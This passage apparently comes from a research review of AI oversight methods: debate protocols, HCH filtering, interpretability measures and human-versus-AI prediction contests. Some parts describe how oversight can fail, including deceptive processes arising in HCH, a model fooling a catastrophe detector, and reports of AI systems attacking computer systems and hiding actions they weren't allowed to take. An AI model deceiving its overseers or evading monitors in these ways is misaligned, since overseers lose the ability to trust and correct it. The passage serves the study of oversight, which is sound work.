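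Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with 100 subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover gains only if it can pick out a subclaim for which 99% is badly wrong, and it can't, because it doesn't know which one is false. In the older form of debate, the honest opponent lost in this situation because it had to find the flaw.

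But a dishonest estimator could respond in the same way to an honest prover. If all 100 subclaims are true, it can say that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Every estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover gains almost nothing, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore works only if the honest prover has a "stable" argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the truth of each subclaim with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. In the example of 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most of 90 published papers support a theory, and 60 do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4. A dishonest estimator would need to give the supporting papers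 a 25% chance of being wrong on average, and an honest prover could gain by challenging one of those figures.

The prover must also be able to answer the original question and every subquestion in its argument correctly, apart from a small share of cases. If both assumptions hold and the argument has d levels, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

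p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. The second guarantee doesn't need a stable argument or a prover that can answer its own subquestions. An obfuscated argument therefore doesn't pay, but neither does a true one that depends on every step being right. Obfuscation stops being a way to win and becomes a reason to reject some true answers.

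The method needs a very large estimator, at least according to the bounds in the proof. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the payoff for a prover that is always right is only 1/4,096. Distinguishing this prover from one that is right 90% of the time requires η to be below a tenth of that payoff, or about 0.000024. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is then about 1.7 billion. It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the bound is far too large to be practical for the example with 90 papers.

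The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at each step, and getting those could take exponential computation. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and became coauthors of the July 2026 version.

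### Checking robust arguments at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limitations with a simpler protocol. The prover commits to an answer for every subclaim. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

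If the prover is lying about the 60 supporting papers, at least 15 of its claims about them are false, so a random draw picks a false one at least a quarter of the time, even if the opponent doesn't know which ones are false. With five levels of this kind, a single run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

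This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The protocol doesn't help with brittle arguments, though, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can if it uses people only to answer questions. If ρ is at least some value at every step of an argument with d levels, any reliable protocol of this kind needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to that value raised to the power d. For a five-level argument in which each claim depends on ten essential subclaims, that is on the order of 100,000 judgements, roughly the number of claims in the whole tree.

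The result makes Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about robust arguments precise. It may matter less for mathematics, where proofs are brittle but a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A single-prover method from July 2026, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, avoids the limit for some computations by assuming that human judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. There is no obvious reason why judgements about a vault or a research paper would follow such a pattern.

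All these protocols also assume that the human's final judgements are correct, or at least define what counts as correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* examines what happens when they aren't. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions and learn from the judge's verdicts, but never see the true answers. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems where the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but where k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. With d = 50, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner given k wrong labels can limit its mistakes to slightly more than k in the long run.

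Lechner and colleagues also found problems that two opposing debaters never learn to solve, although two cooperating debaters learn to solve them after only a fixed number of mistakes. So even when a winning honest strategy exists, competition may not lead the debaters to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error by stating its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. Someone would have to measure both rates for each use, and the first is hard to measure when nobody knows which claims are false.

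### Harmful reasoning inside a tree of people

The strategies that make HCH powerful in theory also make it harder to trust. If people can act as the parts of a computer, the tree can run programs that none of them understands, including programs that pursue goals none of them has. Each person's step might look harmless, such as following a rule and passing on a message.

Such a program could arise without anyone putting it there on purpose. Christiano considered trees with as many as 10^100 people, in which some ideas would spread better than others. For instance, a passage of text might persuade its readers to accept a conclusion and to include the passage in their own messages. Selection among ideas on this scale could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans, and it might produce something that plans and deceives even if everyone in the tree meant well.

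Christiano's proposed remedy is to have the tree check itself. A procedure called Filter passes a record of how HCH reached an answer to a second tree, called filtered HCH. The second tree looks for the best argument that something in the record is harmful, then judges whether people should reject the answer because of that argument. Filtered HCH works like ordinary HCH, except that it puts its own answers through Filter and gives no answer if the check fails. The people checking the record treat it as untrusted, whereas people in the original tree rely on the answers they receive.

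The proposal depends on universality. If a harmful process in the tree is trying to trick people, it must in some sense contain the knowledge of why the trick should work. A checker that dominates the process would have this knowledge too, and could reject the answer. The checker needs a budget larger than that of the process by some factor k, and the extra work gives it more chances to go wrong. To compensate, Filter runs the check three times and takes a majority vote.

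Suppose the original tree turns harmful with probability ε = 0.0001, and k = 10. If the risk grows in proportion to the budget, one check fails with probability kε = 0.001. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three checks fail. If failures are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million, which is roughly 33 times lower than the original risk. The vote helps only if ε is small to begin with. With ε = 0.01 and the same k, each check would fail 10% of the time and the majority 2.8% of the time, which is more often than the tree it is checking.

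The three checks may well not fail independently, because they read the same record and rely on copies of the same person. A passage that misleads one checker will probably mislead the others, and ideas that spread through the tree are likely to be those that mislead many people. If 1% of a single check's failures come from records that would fool all three, those records alone would cause 10 failures in a million, more than three times the total calculated by assuming independence.

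Christiano hoped to limit this by letting each person read only short, restricted messages. A harmful process would then have to span many people, and a small group of checkers might recognise part of it without being exposed to the whole.

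## How much of a trained network's predictive skill has been explained

Splitting an argument into small steps helps an overseer only when someone can express the relevant knowledge as steps. Otherwise, the overseer has to work out what the network has learned by examining its internals, and sceptics expect this to take far more resources than training the network. Researchers can partly test that expectation by replacing parts of a network with explanations of what those parts do and measuring how much of the network's predictive skill remains.

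Suppose somebody says that one neuron in a dog-breed network responds to pointed ears. A researcher can test this by replacing the neuron's output with a person's label for each photograph, which is 1 if the ears are pointed and 0 if they aren't. If the network named 95% of the breeds correctly before and still does, the description covers everything about the neuron that mattered for these photographs. If its accuracy falls to 80%, the neuron was also doing something that the description leaves out.

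### A small network that people can follow

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. The best-known example does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had learned to do this. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles of the two numbers, a and b. It then gives every possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

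cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With k = 1, the answers on either side get 0.998, which is nearly a tie. Other values of k have their near-ties at other answers, so the right answer stands out once the network adds the terms up.

Five values of k accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that fits the formula, the network's error fell. The formula therefore explains essentially all of the network's skill. But mathematicians already knew how to describe modular addition with angles, and nobody knows of a comparable formula for predicting text.

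### What a language model loses

Single neurons in language models often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for units that were easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, then rebuilds the activations from those features. Researchers hope that people can name what each feature stands for. To test an autoencoder, they replace the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how well the model still predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

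In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4. For the GPT-4 series, the researchers chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, which they expected to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

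Other autoencoders may have done worse. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Following a calculation through a network means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

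Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers usually reported the damage on a scale that makes it look small. A model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token on average, and some loss is unavoidable because text is partly random. A well-known Google DeepMind estimate from 2022 put the unavoidable part at 1.69. It also implies that cutting the training compute tenfold multiplies the rest of the loss by about 1.4. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, and deleting the activations at one layer would raise it to 10. For this model, the table compares two ways of describing what an autoencoder preserves.

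| Loss with rebuilt activations | Share of the deletion damage avoided | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | all of it |
| 2.13 | 98% | a tenth |
| 2.32 | 96% | a hundredth |

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's autoencoder work, agreed that compute was the better measure and that comparisons with deletion give misleadingly large numbers. Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting a model's loss into compute, so he usually reports the change in loss.

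Gao also wanted to measure whether people can say when each feature is active. The replacement test doesn't require them to, because it rebuilds the activations from the autoencoder's own numbers rather than from anyone's description of the features. The one-tenth figure for GPT-4 is therefore a generous estimate of how much people understood. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes features that had seemed precise but turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

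### Going back to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. A neuron in an early image model was famous for responding to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

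Cammarata led a project at OpenAI in 2023 that interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives a preliminary estimate that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

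In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the old 1.7% and the new 90% aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The older project scored a description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. That is much closer to a replacement test than deciding that a neuron has one main function. "Pointed shapes" may be a fair summary of a neuron without letting anyone predict how strongly it will respond to a particular pool table.

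Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change his views. He worries that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron that responds to socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labeling every neuron would still leave most of the work of explaining the network undone.

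Goodfire has also run a test that is closer to replacement. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, the 2022 estimate makes this equivalent to training with about a third of the compute. A third is better than a tenth, but the model still computed the remaining 8% of activations itself. The result suggests that people have far fewer neurons to explain for any one piece of text, but it doesn't test whether they can explain them.

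The choice of text also matters, and testingthewaters would like to see results for gibberish, for attempts to make the model misbehave, and for new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An overseer needs explanations that stay accurate on inputs like these, because the vault's thief may well use a plan unlike anything in the training data.

### Replacing the calculation itself

An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model calculated it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, an attempt to replace that calculation. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate what the neurons in each layer contribute to later layers, using a small number of active features. Substituting it for all those neurons produced a "replacement model".

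For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. It also kept the original's attention layers, which move information between words, so it didn't explain that part of the calculation. To study a particular prompt, the researchers added corrections for the replacement's errors, which made its output match the original's exactly. They could then trace which features led to an answer, but they couldn't explain the corrections. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing a prompt of only tens of words could take a few hours of human effort.

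Researchers can't easily tell whether a traced circuit is right unless they already know something about the answer. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* therefore uses a task that others had partly worked out in GPT-2. The model sees a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and has to continue with a number greater than 32. Researchers can compare the traced features with what they already know of the mechanism, but they can't do this for most of what a large model does.

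### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC has dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to answer questions about the network's behaviour.

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count how often it is right. If it is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm with a suitable explanation can estimate the accuracy at least as well, using the same amount of computation, by deducing it from the network's structure.

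The algorithm may run the network on some inputs, but it can't assume that the others are similar. Suppose a network takes n bits of input, and the algorithm's explanation gives no reason to expect a nonzero average output. The algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but the algorithm has to answer 100/2^n, since it has learned about only 100 of the 2^n inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, but the algorithm can't give the right answer without that explanation.

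This restriction makes sampling a fair standard. People can learn from sampling that a network is usually right without learning why. An algorithm that can't generalise from examples can match sampling only if its explanation supplies the reasons. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell this apart from 50%. If the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. Sampling also gives a target for every network without anyone having to judge whether an explanation is readable. *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside.

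An explanation could cheat by simply stating that the accuracy is 95.3%. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. For example, c might be the first number in a list and x the rest. The requirement is then

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where M_θ is the network with parameters θ, π is the explanation, and G is the algorithm's estimate. The right side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The length of π can be at most a constant times the length of θ, so the explanation has no room to list an answer for every context.

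A good explanation could let the algorithm do much better than sampling on rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^−18, so observing one would take around 10^18 runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. But the overseer would still need a catastrophe detector, and ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model might fool it.

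ARC has shown that the approach works for networks with random weights. Its algorithm tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. Suppose the sum of a neuron's inputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the neuron. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the networks have four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The best algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They often took longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers hadn't seriously tried to speed them up.

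However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no predictive skill to explain. Training can create complicated relationships between activations that the algorithm would leave out. ARC suspects that extra information, updated at each training step, could help the algorithm identify the relationships that matter, but it hasn't yet made this work for trained networks in general.

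### Tiny networks that resist explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked most on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete; roughly matches sampling |
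| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial; does not match sampling |

ARC tests for full understanding by counting, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. For the smallest network, the researchers checked 14 yes/no facts about the parameters and made four comparisons between coefficients, each of which counts for one bit. They also found that two pairs of coefficients agree to about one part in 2^11, which adds 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the selection that training applied to the parameters. If so, training can account for every coincidence that the explanation leaves.

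The same method would fail on deeper networks because it goes through the possible cases one at a time, and the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for meaningful features instead. They found that five of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. This is a sensible first step toward finding the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 5, the largest number after leaving out the 9 is 5, which is the second largest in the full list.

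Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to a clear role. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network. But they still couldn't explain the trained network well enough to predict its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider such an explanation a major breakthrough.

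### Explaining a network while it trains

In one version of its conjecture, ARC proposes that for every training algorithm T, there is an algorithm E that finds an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E tracks the training and builds up the explanation as T builds up the network. If both took the same time, the total computation would double, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

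Explaining a network may also require watching its training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient reader can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could work out its reasoning from the finished network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. It has come closest with two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. By late 2025, its researchers thought they could collect the necessary information during training, but they were still looking for an efficient way to turn it into an estimate.

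Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, calls it a risky bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that mathematicians find surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent finds, but puts the chance at less than 50-50. He is much more confident that explanations exist.

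### Why two large teams changed course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

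Some of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving tasks this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" in such cases, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

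Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text are making progress. This is evidence about the methods the team tried, but it doesn't show how much effort a complete explanation requires. A team might sensibly turn to other methods even if a complete explanation were feasible, because it could arrive too late to help with today's models.

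### Reading the shortfall

The 432-parameter network is the strongest evidence that understanding takes more work than learning. Training it takes very little computation, yet skilled researchers put substantial effort into explaining it and failed. But they worked largely by hand, while Christiano's bet is about what an automated search could do once somebody knows how to set it up. Their failure shows that nobody has the right method yet, but we can't infer from it how much computation that method would need.

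Researchers have also used less compute to explain large models than developers use to train them. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, using about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version took. More compute might not fix a method that looks for the wrong units, but the shortfall in these experiments can't show that explanation would fail if it used as much compute as training.

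An overseer may not need all of a model's skill explained. Auditors have found secrets that researchers planted in models, and they did so without a complete explanation of those models. But nobody chooses what a partial explanation leaves out. If the explained version of a model performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute, the explanation leaves out roughly what the original model learned beyond the weaker one. Facts that people don't know seem more likely to be in that missing part than in the rest.

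Measurements across networks of different sizes would help most to show whether explaining a network inherently takes a lot of computation or current methods are just immature. Researchers could fix a standard, such as matching the performance of a network trained with 90% of the compute, and record how much computation an automated method needs to reach it. If the method needed about twice the training compute at every size, an overseer could probably keep up. If that multiple kept rising as networks grew, the trend would support the sceptics, although a better method could still reverse it.

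To test whether a partial explanation is enough, one team could plant dangerous facts in many models, and another could look for them using explanations of varying completeness. If the second team found nearly all the facts long before it had explained most of a model's skill, an overseer could do without the rest of the explanation. If the facts it missed were mostly in the unexplained part, Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons would be justified. The planted facts would have to resemble what models learn in ordinary training.

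Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

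## How people and explicit models have fared against learned predictors

Besides reading a network, overseers can gain knowledge by studying the network's subject themselves, writing explicit models of it, or sharing the work among many helpers. Sceptics expect these methods to fall behind gradient descent, and researchers have now run enough contests to show where they do. One important difference from oversight is that people in these contests usually can't see the predictor's answers, whereas an overseer can see them and may also see the calculation behind them.

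### Guessing the next word

Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token of a text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people try it. The participants read random passages from web pages, guessing each next token and then seeing the right one. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, also beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

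The format explains some of the gap between people and models. Tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. But this filter also removed many rare names, where a model's broad training data helps it most, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the format.

Choosing the most likely token is also easier than the task models train for, which is to give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. No person could do that, so in a second experiment 54 people saw pairs of tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a small model, and said how likely each was to be the original. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people predict worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This estimate is less reliable, because some players found the scoring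 hard to understand and they could choose from only 11 probabilities. The method also penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, even if they understand the text well.

The result surprised some people because humans wrote much more coherently than GPT-2 did. But predicting text requires weighing all the plausible continuations instead of finding one good one, and that takes knowledge such as how common different surnames are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the result may reflect the models' greater general knowledge and doesn't show that they plan well. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people who study a language model's internals should expect the model to have more information about a text than they do.

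An unaided person therefore has no hope of matching even a small, old model at its own task. It is less clear how much an overseer loses as a result. Most facts about surname frequency are harmless, and the overseer can get the model's predictions by running it. The participants also had no reference books and no access to the model, so we can't infer from their scores what people could have learned from it.

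### Forecasting world events

Forecasting questions are closer to what an overseer might need to know. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, chosen by their performance on other questions. Both teams answered the same 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

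Metaculus compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 for the bots means they gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 0.57 instead of 0.70. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap between the teams could easily be due to chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

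Individually, nine of the ten professionals still collected more points than any single bot. Teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, but combining all 173 did clearly worse. An overseer built from many assistants may have the same problem if it weights weak assistants as heavily as strong ones.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these in May. It takes other questions from prediction markets, and these are more often about one-off events.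 On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

The comparison has two weaknesses: the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and comparing them with systems answering later questions requires a statistical adjustment that the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets rapidly improving systems against human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is correct.

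The other weakness is that entrants receive the current market price on the market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters had scored worse than this price by August, and that no forecaster had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number tested. A system could therefore do very well by repeating the price, which already combines the knowledge of many traders. Parity on these questions doesn't show that the system has much information beyond what the price reflects.

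AI systems have also beaten people in live competition. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

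These results may be good news for overseers with AI assistants, though they look bad for unaided people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that the bots' main advantage is how much explicit research they can do. In half an hour, a language model can do research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian election board's website. The author thinks the models' judgement is generally still worse than people's, but that judgement matters less when evidence supports nearly every part of a forecast.

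If so, much of the knowledge behind the winning forecasts is in documents that a person could check, unlike the unlabelled rows of Christiano's matrix. The exception is how the model weighs the evidence, because its written reasons may not be the ones that determined its forecast. Contests score only the forecast, so we can't tell from the results how much of a bot's success comes from the documents and how much from the way it weighs them.

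The vault's owner also needs to know what will happen if the system carries out a certain plan. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. An overseer therefore can't assume that assistants who forecast elections well will be equally good at judging plans.

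### Weather forecasting with and without the equations

In weather forecasting, learned predictors can be compared with one of the most successful explicit models people have built. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of model. Its physics-based model, the IFS, divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies equations for how air, heat and water move. Its learned model, the AIFS, is a neural network trained by gradient descent to predict how the weather changes.

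The learned model is now better than the physics model on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, published in May 2026, reports errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The learned model's rain forecasts are about as good as those the physics model issues up to a day later. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better, although it tends to underestimate their strength.

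It also needs far less computing. When ECMWF (2025) began issuing sets of 51 learned forecasts, it said that they took less than a tenth of the time and about a thousandth of the energy of its physics-based forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a learned forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The US weather agency, NOAA (2025), reports that a 16-day forecast from its learned model takes about 0.3% of the computing resources that its physics model needs. That model, too, is better at predicting cyclone paths and somewhat worse at predicting their strength.

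ECMWF's learned model uses less energy than its physics model partly because it has a coarser grid, with points 31 kilometres apart rather than 9. The computation a physics model needs grows roughly with the cube of its resolution, because a finer grid has more points in both horizontal directions and needs shorter time steps. Running the physics model at 31 kilometres would therefore cut its computation about fortyfold. The learned model would still use perhaps a twenty-fifth as much energy as this coarser physics model, which would also forecast less accurately than the 9-kilometre version.

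The figures also leave out training, as a NOAA scientist told TechSpot. A weather service that issues several forecasts a day can spread the resources used in training over thousands of runs. But to be competitive, an overseer must use only slightly more resources than training the predictor did.

In weather forecasting, gradient descent has outdone explicit science at prediction. Meteorologists know the equations and have spent decades improving the programs that solve them, but their forecasts still have larger errors than the learned model's. Upgrades to ECMWF's physics model made the gain in forecast skill in 2025 the largest in over a decade, yet the learned model was still ahead on most measures afterwards.

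The learned model still relied on physics to make this progress. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that learned weather models mostly depend on a dataset called ERA5 and on the physics model's daily picture of the atmosphere. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather, for which ECMWF uses a physics model to consistently fill in the places and times that observations don't cover. The learned model trains mainly on these reconstructions, and every new forecast starts from a picture of the current atmosphere made by combining the latest observations with a short physics-based forecast. The paper also reports that building some physical constraints into the learned model substantially improved its rain forecasts.

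A change to the physics model in 2026 showed how closely the learned model depends on it. The change improved how the physics model represents sea ice and the exchange between ocean and atmosphere, so the learned model's forecasts began from a slightly different picture. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the existing learned model worse. Adding five months of data from the new system to the last stages of its training helped, but errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground still rose by as much as 30% when the team took the physics model's new picture as the truth. When the team compared forecasts with observations, the learned model still generally predicted these temperatures better than the physics model did.

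So the contest is between physics alone and physics plus gradient descent, and it can't show that gradient descent would have won from raw observations. Explicit models may also contain some knowledge that the learned ones lack. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that NOAA's hybrid system, which combines its learned and physics-based sets of forecasts, consistently beat both in testing. If a forecaster who already has the learned forecast can still improve it using the physics one, then neither model epistemically dominates the other. The evidence isn't conclusive, because averaging a larger set of forecasts can reduce errors even when the added forecasts contain no new information.

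Meteorologists can find some of the learned model's faults without predicting better than it does. They know that it underestimates the strength of cyclones because they can check its predictions against measurements of each storm. The vault's owner has no such measurement of whether the diamond is there. An explicit model could still give people an independent reason to question a prediction, as long as it covers the fact that matters.

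### Splitting a task among people who see only part of it

Amplification is supposed to raise people above their unaided level, so the contests so far between people and learned predictors may underestimate how well a well-organised group could do. Ought, a research organisation, spent several years testing whether people could split up hard tasks when each person saw only a small part. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* notes that a careless answer anywhere in the tree of subtasks can spoil the final answer.

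In an early test, people passed work along a line instead of splitting it into a tree. From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on problems that needed both mathematical insight and a program. Each person had ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem before. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each.

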